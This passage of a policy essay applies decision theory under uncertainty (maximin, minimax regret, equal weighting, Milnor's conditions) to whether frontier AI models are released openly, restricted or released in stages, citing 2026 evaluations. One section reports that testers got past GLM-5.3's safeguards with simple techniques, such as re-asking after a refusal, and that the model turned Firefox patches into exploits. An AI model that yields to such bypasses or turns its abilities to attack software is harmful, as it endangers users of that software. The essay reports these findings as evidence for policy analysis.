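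No published analysis seems to test AI access policies across many simulated futures and measure both misuse and power concentration. *Tough enough?* describes a climate policy study that suggests what such an analysis might look like. Robalino and Lempert modelled how companies choose between energy technologies and used a search program to find 1,611 varied but plausible futures. They identified the five inputs that mattered most and compared carbon taxes alone, subsidies alone, and both together. The combination did better if climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. They then searched the full range of inputs for counterexamples.

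A similar study of AI would need to model misuse and power concentration together. For misuse, it would have to include how much an AI model helps attackers with different skills and budgets, how quickly defenders respond, and how soon a restricted model leaks or a rival matches it. For concentration, it would need the number of organisations with the strongest models, how much power a lead of a few months gives them, and the chance each year that courts, voters or rivals could remove someone who abused that power. Some inputs, such as the lag between closed and open models, would affect both.

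The climate researchers could also discard any future whose model failed to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. There is no such record for disasters caused by AI misuse or AI power concentration, so the analysts would have to keep a much wider set of futures. Advocates of openness and of restriction should each contribute the futures they fear most and be able to challenge the other side's causal assumptions.

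Risk modelling has to trace how a hazard leads to harm and estimate how likely and severe that harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management (2025)* finds that practice in AI is still fragmented, and argues that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. RAND's method doesn't require analysts to agree on a single estimate, because they can try many. But they still need a plausible range for each input. For the chance of removing an entrenched government with advanced AI, that range may be so wide that every policy fails somewhere in it.

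Even so, a rough model could be worth building. Only two of the 17 inputs in the terrorism insurance study made much difference to the answer. If the choice over AI access turned out to depend mainly on how quickly defenders catch up and whether outsiders could remove abusive controllers, researchers would know which evidence to collect first. Each side would also know which assumptions it most needed to defend.

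## Why the rules disagree and how to choose among them

The rules lead to different choices from the same scores. The table below compares them, first for a choice between open release and restricted access, then with staged release added. It includes equal weighting, a rule associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives every state the same probability (here one third) and then takes the expected value.

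| Rule | Open or restricted? | With staged release added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, misuse 0.1, concentration 0.1 | Open | Open |
| Expected value, misuse 0.5, concentration 0.1 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Equal weighting | Open (53.3 to 51.7) | Staged (55) |
| Maximin | Open | Staged |
| Hurwicz's mixture of best and worst | Open | Staged if α is below 0.625, open if above |
| Lowest expected value, misuse up to 0.4, concentration up to 0.2 | Restricted | Restricted |
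| Lowest expected value, ranges swapped | Open | Open |
| Minimax regret | Restricted | Staged |
| Precaution, with catastrophe below 20 | Neither | Staged |
| Most states passed, mark of 30 | Tie | Staged |
| Most states passed, mark of 60 | Restricted | Restricted |
| Most states passed, mark of 90 | Open | Open |

### What reverses a verdict

Some reversals depend on which disaster people rank as worse. Maximin favours open release because its worst score is 10, compared with 5 for restricted access. If those two scores were swapped, maximin would favour restricted access instead. Minimax regret would favour restricted access in both cases.

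The ranking can also depend on which options are considered. Under minimax regret, adding forced dispersal put open release ahead of restricted access. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, show that under this rule an added option can change the order of the others only if it is the single best option in at least one state. Staged release is not the best in any state, so adding it did not change the order of the other two. Forced dispersal and the worldwide halt each had the top score in one state. People who use the rule therefore need to argue about feasibility only for options that would be the best in some state.

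The choice of probability ranges and pass marks can also change which policy ranks first. Swapping the ranges for misuse and concentration puts open release first instead of restricted access, and each of the three policies ranks first at some pass mark.

All these changes reflect disagreements about how bad an outcome is, what governments can do, how likely a danger is, or what result is good enough. But a verdict can also change when an analyst describes the same states in more detail, without learning anything new about AI. Suppose the analyst splits the calm state into "calm, and AI progress slows" and "calm, and AI keeps improving", with the same scores in both. Under equal weighting, each of the four states now gets a quarter of the weight. Open release averages 65, staged release 62.5 and restricted access 58.75, so open release replaces staged release as the winner. If the analyst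 instead splits the misuse state into biological and cyber attacks, restricted access wins with 56.25, ahead of staged release with 52.5 and open release with 42.5.

### Milnor's conditions

It is natural to look for a rule that avoids all these problems. The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied the question for RAND and published his results as a book chapter in 1954. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule might meet when people know nothing about the probabilities. In plain words, the main ones are:

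- **Ranking:** the rule puts all the options in order, with ties allowed.
- **Symmetry:** the names of the options and states make no difference.
- **Dominance:** an option that scores higher than another in every state ranks above it.
- **Extra options:** adding an option does not change the order of the others.
- **Bonus:** adding the same number of points to every score in one column does not change the order.
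- **Duplicate columns:** repeating a column does not change the order.
- **Coin toss:** if two options tie, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

Suppes (1955), reviewing the book *Decision Processes*, reports that Milnor tested equal weighting, maximin, Hurwicz's mixture and minimax regret against a list of requirements, and that none of the four rules met them all.

Equal weighting breaks the duplicate-columns condition, as splitting the calm state showed. Maximin breaks the bonus condition, because its choice changed when the misuse state became nine points worse under every policy. Minimax regret breaks the extra-options condition.

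Hurwicz's mixture violates the bonus condition and, unless α is 0, the coin-toss condition. Suppose one option scores 100 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, and another scores 0 and 100. With α at 0.7, the mixture gives each a value of 70. Tossing a coin between them averages 50 in both states, so its value is only 50.

No rule can meet all six conditions. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, sets out Milnor's theorem that equal weighting is the only rule that meets the ranking, symmetry, dominance, extra-options and bonus conditions. Equal weighting breaks the sixth, the duplicate-columns condition.

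Giving up the bonus condition also has a drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified proof that any fixed ranking of options that satisfies symmetry, a form of dominance and the duplicate-columns condition can depend only on each option's best and worst scores. On the shared table, such a ranking would have to ignore the 50 that open release gets under abusive controllers and the 70 that restricted access gets when attackers are strong, even though the argument over access is mostly about those two numbers.

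Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, reaches a similar impossibility without the bonus condition. He strengthens dominance slightly, so that an option ranks higher if it is at least as good in every state and better in one. His proof is short:

1. One option scores 2 and 1 in two states, and another scores 1 and 2. By symmetry, they tie.
2. Duplicate the second state. The options now score 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2, and they should still tie.
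3. Add an option that scores 2, 2, 1. It has the same scores as 1, 2, 2 in a different order, so those two tie.
4. The option with 2, 2, 1 must therefore tie with the one with 2, 1, 1. But it is better in one state and no worse in the others, so it should rank higher.

The economist Ken Binmore thinks equal weighting has a fatal fault because its results depend on how people divide up the states. Gustafsson replies that this objection would rule out every plausible rival too. One solution would be to find the correct division. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them. That would probably produce an enormous number of states. We would have to divide the misuse state, for example, by pathogen, target and season, and nobody could fill in the resulting table.

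Milnor proved that maximin is the only rule that meets both a technical condition about small changes in scores and every listed condition except bonus. Puppe and Schlag found that his proof assumes any score could occur in any state. In the shared table, every calm score is at least 80 and every other score is at most 70. If no possible policy could change that, a rule that used only the calm scores and ignored both dangers would meet the same conditions. Allowing for a policy that does badly in the calm state, such as a worldwide halt, removes this loophole, though Puppe and Schlag need one further condition to recover Milnor's result.

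Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which condition to give up. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, treats the extra-options condition as particularly important, the bonus condition as less important and the duplicate-columns condition as unimportant, so it favours equal weighting. This may be sensible where engineers agree on a natural list of states, but in the dispute over AI access it would let whoever lists the states decide the result.

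### Comparisons on real planning problems

An impossibility proof shows that rules can disagree, but not how often they do. Water engineers have some evidence on this. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti of Lake Como in Italy, whose operator faces two opposed risks. Keeping the lake high stores snowmelt for farmers to use in summer but makes floods more likely, and keeping it low does the reverse. Giuliani and Castelletti compared 19 policies for releasing water in 28 climate scenarios, using maximin, minimax regret, equal weighting, Hurwicz's mixture and maximax, which judges each policy only by its best outcome. They found that analysts can underestimate how well the system would perform if they use a rule that does not fit the decision-maker's preferences.

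McPhail and colleagues compared ten measures of robustness on the same 19 policies and on two other problems. One was a choice among 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and other water sources in Adelaide, tested in 125 scenarios. The other was a choice among 11 flood-protection plans for the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, tested in 3,000 scenarios. For every two measures, they checked how often both put a pair of plans in the same order. Agreement of 100% means the two measures ordered every pair the same way, and 0% means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

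| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret and equal weighting | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal weighting | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The familiar rules agreed most of the time. The low figures for maximin in Adelaide are partly due to ties, because many plans failed completely in their worst scenario and maximin ranked them equally. Even a rule based only on the best case mostly agreed with maximin on the Waas.

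Less familiar measures sometimes reversed the ranking. One, undesirable deviations, adds up how far a policy falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios. At Lake Como, with the same policies and scenarios, it ranked 97% of policy pairs the same way as minimax regret for flooding but only 6% for irrigation. McPhail and colleagues attribute the difference to a drop in summer water whose timing varies between scenarios, which skewed the irrigation results.

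They find that two measures tend to agree if they make similar calculations, or if one plan does better than another fairly consistently across the scenarios. But open release is well ahead of restricted access in two columns of the shared table and far behind it in the other. When all three options are included, maximin and minimax regret agree on two of the three pairs but disagree on open release against restricted access, the pair people argue about most.

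Rules that order most pairs of policies the same way can still pick different winners. Nineteen policies make 171 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves eight or nine pairs in a different order, and one of those could be the top two.

The way analysts find their options can also matter. They can design the best policy for each scenario and then test which is most robust, or they can search for a robust policy directly. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Lake Como and a proposed Australian reservoir. They found that the choice can make a significant difference when the scenarios vary widely, though how much depends on the robustness measure. The debate over AI access has mostly followed the first approach, since advocates tend to propose the policy that suits the scenario they fear.

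### Picking the rule that suits the conclusion

An advocate who can choose the rule, the ranges, the pass mark and the columns can justify any of the three policies without changing a score. Manski describes a related practice, choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance, as "conflating science and advocacy". He thinks the public and the scientific community encourage it by rewarding strong, simple findings.

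It is hard to show that anyone in this dispute has picked a decision rule to support a policy they already favoured. Most advocates never name a rule, so there is no stated choice to examine. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship may find worst-case reasoning about concentrated power convincing and also favour open models, without having picked the reasoning to support the policy.

It can be fair to judge a decision rule by its results. A standard objection to maximin, for example, is that it gives absurd answers in simple cases. But the reasoning becomes circular when the only example in a rule's favour is the case in dispute, so it is reasonable to ask advocates whether they would accept the same rule elsewhere. Someone who uses maximin to argue for restricting AI models should be able to say what it implies about vaccines or nuclear power.

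One remedy is to fix the rule before filling in the table. *Sustainable decision making in climate change adaptation* explains that knowing the possible outcomes can bias the choice of criteria, but that water planners often know their options beforehand and so cannot choose the criteria first. The same is true here, because everyone in the debate knows roughly which policy does badly in which state. Fixing the rule would also increase the temptation to adjust the scores. If both sides had agreed to use maximin to choose between open release and restricted access, supporters of restriction could win by raising just one score from 5 to 11.

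Another remedy is to report the verdict under every rule. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures and recommended using several together. Reporting every verdict makes it much harder to hide an inconvenient result and shows which conclusions depend on the rule. But when the verdicts differ, someone still has to choose, and counting them does not help. In the table of verdicts, open release beats restricted access in six rows and loses in four. Without Hurwicz's mixture and the pass mark of 90, each wins four. The count depends on which rules the person making the table includes, much as the number of states depends on how that person divides up the possibilities.

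A more modest demand is that people apply the same rule to both risks. This would stop someone from judging concentration by its worst case and misuse by its track record. It is a good test of an individual argument, but it cannot settle the dispute because people on both sides can pass it. For example, someone who consistently follows maximin chooses open release over restricted access, while someone who consistently follows minimax regret chooses restricted access.

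People could also spread their confidence over several rules. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in maximin and 40% in minimax regret. If each rule's vote is weighted by that confidence, open release wins, 60 to 40. But maximin favours open release by only 5 points, whereas minimax regret favours restricted access by 15. If the size of each lead also counts, restricted access wins, 6 to 3 (40% of 15 against 60% of 5). The person therefore needs a further rule for combining the two, and adding up weighted leads is itself a kind of expected value, which a convinced follower of maximin has no reason to accept.

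This is the start of a regress, which McPhail and colleagues call the problem of "deciding how to decide". Using a rule to choose among rules may only repeat the original disagreement. Maximin leads to open release, with scores of 10, 50 and 100, and minimax regret leads to restricted access, with scores of 70, 5 and 80. Someone who uses either of these rules to choose between the two will pick the rule they used.

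Some rules may still be better than others despite the regress, because every argument has to stop somewhere and some stopping points are better than others. A legislature, for example, could choose a rule by an ordinary vote. That would make the choice democratically legitimate, but it would not prove that the rule was right. Members who could work out which policy each rule led to would probably vote for the rule that gave them the policy they wanted.

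### The case for returning to expected value

Calculating expected value with rough probabilities avoids several of these problems. If the calm state has a probability of 0.8 and someone splits it into two states with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the expected values do not change. Adding an option does not affect the order of the others, and neither does adding the same number of points to a whole column. Of the conditions listed above, expected value violates only symmetry, because it treats a likely state differently from an unlikely one. Symmetry is reasonable only for people who know nothing about which state is more likely.

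A reader of the post on Hurwicz's criterion draws a similar lesson from its theorem, that people who refuse to assign probabilities cannot have an adequate rule because they have no principled way to weigh the outcomes between the best and the worst. This may go slightly too far, since minimax regret does take account of some of those outcomes, although its ranking depends on which options are available. But the other rules often need judgements of likelihood anyway. Followers of maximin have to decide which disasters are realistic, and followers of the lowest-expected-value rule have to set an upper bound. Stating a probability lets other people see that judgement and criticise it.

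The probabilities also do not have to be exact, because small errors near the tie line lead to small losses. With misuse at 0.25 and concentration at 0.15, open release beats restricted access by 3.75 points. If a better estimate of misuse would have been 0.3, choosing open release loses only 0.25 points, but if it would have been 0.5, the loss is 16.25 points. Expected value therefore works with rough probabilities but not with very wrong ones, and people in this debate disagree by enough for the difference to matter.

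Savage's theorem is the usual support for expected value, but Binmore points out that Savage thought it preposterous to apply the theory outside "small worlds", where people can consider every possibility in advance. Nobody can do that for the future of AI, so expected value has no special authority here and is at best a useful habit. The other rules use the same table of possibilities, so a possibility missing from it is a problem for them too.

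Advocates can also pick probabilities to suit their conclusions. The likely result is what Manski calls "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and each side presents its own as exact. Giving ranges would be more honest, but if a range crosses the tie line, the chooser again needs a rule for ranges.

Probability estimates for power concentration are especially hard to check, and a forecaster with no evidence may assign every possibility the same probability without noticing. Someone who asks only whether those in control would abuse their power might say 50%. Someone who considers abuse by companies, abuse by governments and no abuse separately might give each a third, which makes the probability of abuse 67%.

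## Whether a workable middle option exists

Maximin, minimax regret, equal weighting and the precautionary test all select staged release, but only because of its scores in the shared table. The most doubtful score is the 45 in the misuse state, which holds only if defenders use the delay well and attackers don't get an equally strong model during it.

Suppose leaks or rival releases cut staged release's 45 in the misuse state to 20. Maximin still favors staged release, because its worst outcome of 20 is better than the other options' 10 and 5. But its regret in the misuse state rises from 25 to 50, above restricted access's maximum regret of 45, so minimax regret again favors restricted access. Equal weighting again favors open release, which averages 53.3 to staged release's 46.7.

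The weakened version of staged release never has the highest expected value. Three quarters of open release's score plus one quarter of restricted access's gives 25, 38.75 and 95 in the three states, while staged release scores 20, 35 and 85. Staged release therefore has a lower expected value than this average whatever the probabilities, so at least one of the other two policies must beat it. In the misuse state, it needs to score more than 30 to have the highest expected value for at least some probabilities, more than 25 to win under minimax regret, and more than 10 to win under maximin.

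The calculation is a little unfair to staged release, because leaks and rival releases would weaken restricted access too. If restricted access's score fell from 70 to 45, staged release's regret in that state would return to 25, and minimax regret would choose staged release again. With staged release at 20, restricted access wins only if it scores above 65. The strongest evidence against staged release would therefore be that a short delay fails where a long one would work, for example because defenders need years.

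### Four ways to delay

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment. National AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would test each model before publishing it. Most models would stay open. A model that crossed a threshold but was useful to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Other researchers could use it in a "sandbox" without receiving the weights.

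This plan has no end date. A model stays closed for as long as nobody can release it safely, and the proposal allows for the possibility that most of the world will never get some models. For those models, tiered release is the same as restricted access, and its score in the concentration state should be closer to 5 than to 35. The institutes would gain the power to decide which models the public can ever own. They would also have to agree with one another, since anyone can download an open model from a country with laxer rules. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks.

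Delaying the release of a model's weights leaves the decision to the developer. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai held back the weights to finish its safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

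The weights were out by the end of September. Anthropic's researchers then tested the safeguards and got round them between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But testers at the UK's AI Security Institute also had little trouble with two other open models, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* When one of the models refused a task, they usually just asked again. Z.ai's delay may have helped its partners prepare, but it did not produce safeguards that lasted. Z.ai also decided by itself how long the delay should be and when the work was finished.

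Vetted access gives defenders a strong model before anyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. It offered the model only to organisations it trusted, through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived about five months later.

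This is the best evidence that a delay can be useful. It also shows how much power whoever decides gets, because Anthropic chose whose software would become safer first. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, since many public services lack the capacity to defend themselves. Vetted access also doesn't settle whether or when the public gets the model.

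Export controls put a government in charge of who can use a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risks from open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

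Advanced chips are one chokepoint, and controlling them slows foreign developers in general, whereas the June directive stopped access to two particular models. Of the four approaches, export controls give the most power to whoever decides, since one department could cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

An essay in Tech Policy Press takes a fifth position. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Someone would have to decide what level is acceptable, and users could still remove the developer's safeguards.

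### How much time a delay buys

A developer can hold back its own weights for as long as it likes, but this protects people only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The lag between open and closed models therefore limits what any one developer's delay can achieve. Several groups estimated the lag in 2026, mostly by taking what an open model can do and looking back for the first closed model that could do as much:

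- May, general ability: an average of four months since January, according to the research group Epoch AI
- July, hacking: four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to AISI
- September, length of tasks that models can complete: about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)
- October, hacking: six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*
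- 3 December, general ability: 93 days, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

These estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. The Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index that Raschka used, and Fable 5.1 had come out only 64 days before Kimi's weights. But on simulated networks that AISI built to test hacking, Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was about five months older than Kimi's weights, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The gap may be wider in hacking partly because closed models jumped ahead in the spring. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

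The estimated gap also depends on the kind of test. AISI's July estimate of four months comes from tasks that each test a particular skill, while its estimate of up to seven months comes from long attacks that a model has to plan and carry out alone. AISI gives the second estimate less weight because it used fewer tests and because a model may get stuck due to poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

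The lag also depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. The country matters even more, since the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, developers' lead is longer than estimated. A longer lead gives defenders more time if developers share the private models with them, but it also gives more power to the people who control those models. A longer delay may therefore raise the score of staged release in the misuse state and lower it in the concentration state.

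### Whether a few months are enough

Kapoor and Narayanan think that nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They compare it with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort could work at least partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and other states can match the strongest models within months.

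A government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to keep adding controls. It might begin with tests before release, then require licences, restrict open weights, and limit even paid access to capable models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, restrict AI researchers' travel. They also warn that one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system. The damage would be worse if governments had relied on it and neglected other defences.

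This is a strong argument against keeping models closed for decades, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept could help defenders. They differ from supporters of staged release mainly over how much those months are worth.

In cybersecurity they may be worth a lot, as Project Glasswing suggests. But after someone finds a flaw, developers have to write a fix and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned these fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start is therefore less useful if updates reach people slowly, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw.

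Some people think the head start is already over. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that nobody can now limit AI's hacking abilities to people with good intentions.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more attacks but not a new level of danger. "Black October" followed a few weeks later, when researchers disclosed one critical vulnerability after another in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and says "fine" may not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent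 period.

Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for five months by the time a comparable open model arrived, so neither the calm after GLM-5.3's release nor the trouble in October shows what an open Mythos would have done in April. Lambert may be right that people exaggerated the danger, but it may also look exaggerated because of the delay.

Defences against biological attacks are harder to build. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. These measures need laws, equipment and international agreement, and Amodei thinks defences against an engineered virus would take years. A delay of three to seven months might therefore justify something like the original 45 for cyber attacks but only the weakened 20 for biological ones.

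It would make sense to wait longer before publishing biology abilities than cybersecurity abilities, but a general-purpose model has both in the same set of weights. A developer could publish it early only after removing the dangerous biology knowledge. Researchers are developing methods for this, known as machine unlearning. *Beyond the Binary* calls them promising but notes that nobody knows whether they would withstand attempts to retrain the model to restore the knowledge. Until these methods can withstand retraining, the slowest defence determines how long a government should wait, and rival developers are unlikely to wait that long.

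### Checks on the people in control

The opposite fix is to keep the strongest models closed and make abuse by their controllers less damaging. If restricted access's score in the concentration state rises from 5 to 15, maximin switches from open release to restricted access. To beat staged release as well, restricted access would need a score above 35 in that state, or above 20 if staged release has the weakened score.

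Two developers gave outside evaluators access in late 2026. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

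The concentration state assumes that the controllers would abuse their power, so assessors raise the score only if they would limit the harm that such controllers do. An abusive company might use its right to redact to withhold evidence of abuse as confidential, or narrow the agreed scope so that nobody looked for it. METR can also only publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners work for authorities that can punish a bank. If a company threw its assessors out, that would at least warn the public.

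Even so, a rise from 5 to 15 is less than a quarter of the way to open release's 50. Six outsiders who can see most of what employees see might notice executives using a secret model against their rivals early enough for a court or a government to step in. That seems enough to justify 15 for abuse by a company.

Assessing developers does not justify a score of 15 for abuse by a government, because assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI may never learn what an army or a secret police force does with a model. Suppose restricted access scores 20 if companies are the abusers and still 5 if governments are. Maximin ranks each option by its worst score, here 5, so open release wins again. Under this rule, checks on developers make no difference until governments have checks as well, although they would raise the expected value of restricted access.

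Courts are the most obvious check on governments. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include American law's protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. For example, in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court quickly and prove the case there. If the same rule applied to AI, an official could not keep a model closed for years just by refusing to decide.

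This would limit a government's power to stop others from publishing, but not what it could do with the models it kept for itself. To limit that use, a legislature could require agencies to record how they use restricted models and let a committee that includes opposition members inspect the records. Both checks depend on officials obeying the law. In the worst case, the government ignores the courts and the committee, so someone who judges restricted access by its worst case would still score it 5.

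Rival models could limit a government's lead without relying on anyone's good behaviour. If developers in other countries publish comparable weights within three to seven months, even a lawless government has only a short lead. This may be a better reason than any assessor to raise restricted access's power-concentration score from 5 to 15. The same rival models would make restricted access less effective against attackers, but if its misuse score fell from 70 to 45, its worst score would still be 15. Under maximin, which ranks options by their worst score, the case for restricting American models may therefore be strongest when the restriction works only partly.

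### Countries that depend on foreign models

Most of these checks protect people in the developer's country. Foreign users have no vote in American elections, and the June directive showed that a hospital or ministry abroad could lose access to a model overnight. Supporters of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it relies on, therefore object to restricted access even if those who control it behave well at home.

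An article in Just Security says that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build frontier models from scratch, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. They need models they can adapt to their own languages and laws. Open weights also give them stability because, as AISI notes, the provider can't change or withdraw a model that people are already running on their own machines.

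Many of these uses do not need the strongest models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Tiered release would leave such models open. The objection is more serious for defence. A country whose hospitals face attackers with Mythos-level tools needs an equally strong model, and under Project Glasswing an American company decided who got early access to one.

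A country that uses open models can keep the weights it has downloaded, but it still depends on the developer for the next version, and the leading open developers are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, a country that refused to use Chinese models would be 177 days behind the best closed model instead of 93. The Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

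Foreign governments also have reason to fill in the shared table differently. An American official might raise restricted access's concentration score to 15 because of the assessors and courts, while a Brazilian official, whom those courts do not protect, leaves it at 5. If they agree on every other score and both use maximin to choose between open release and restricted access, the American will choose restricted access and the Brazilian open release. Staged release could satisfy both, but the Brazilian would want a guarantee that Brazil's defenders get the models during the delay, and some say in when it ends.
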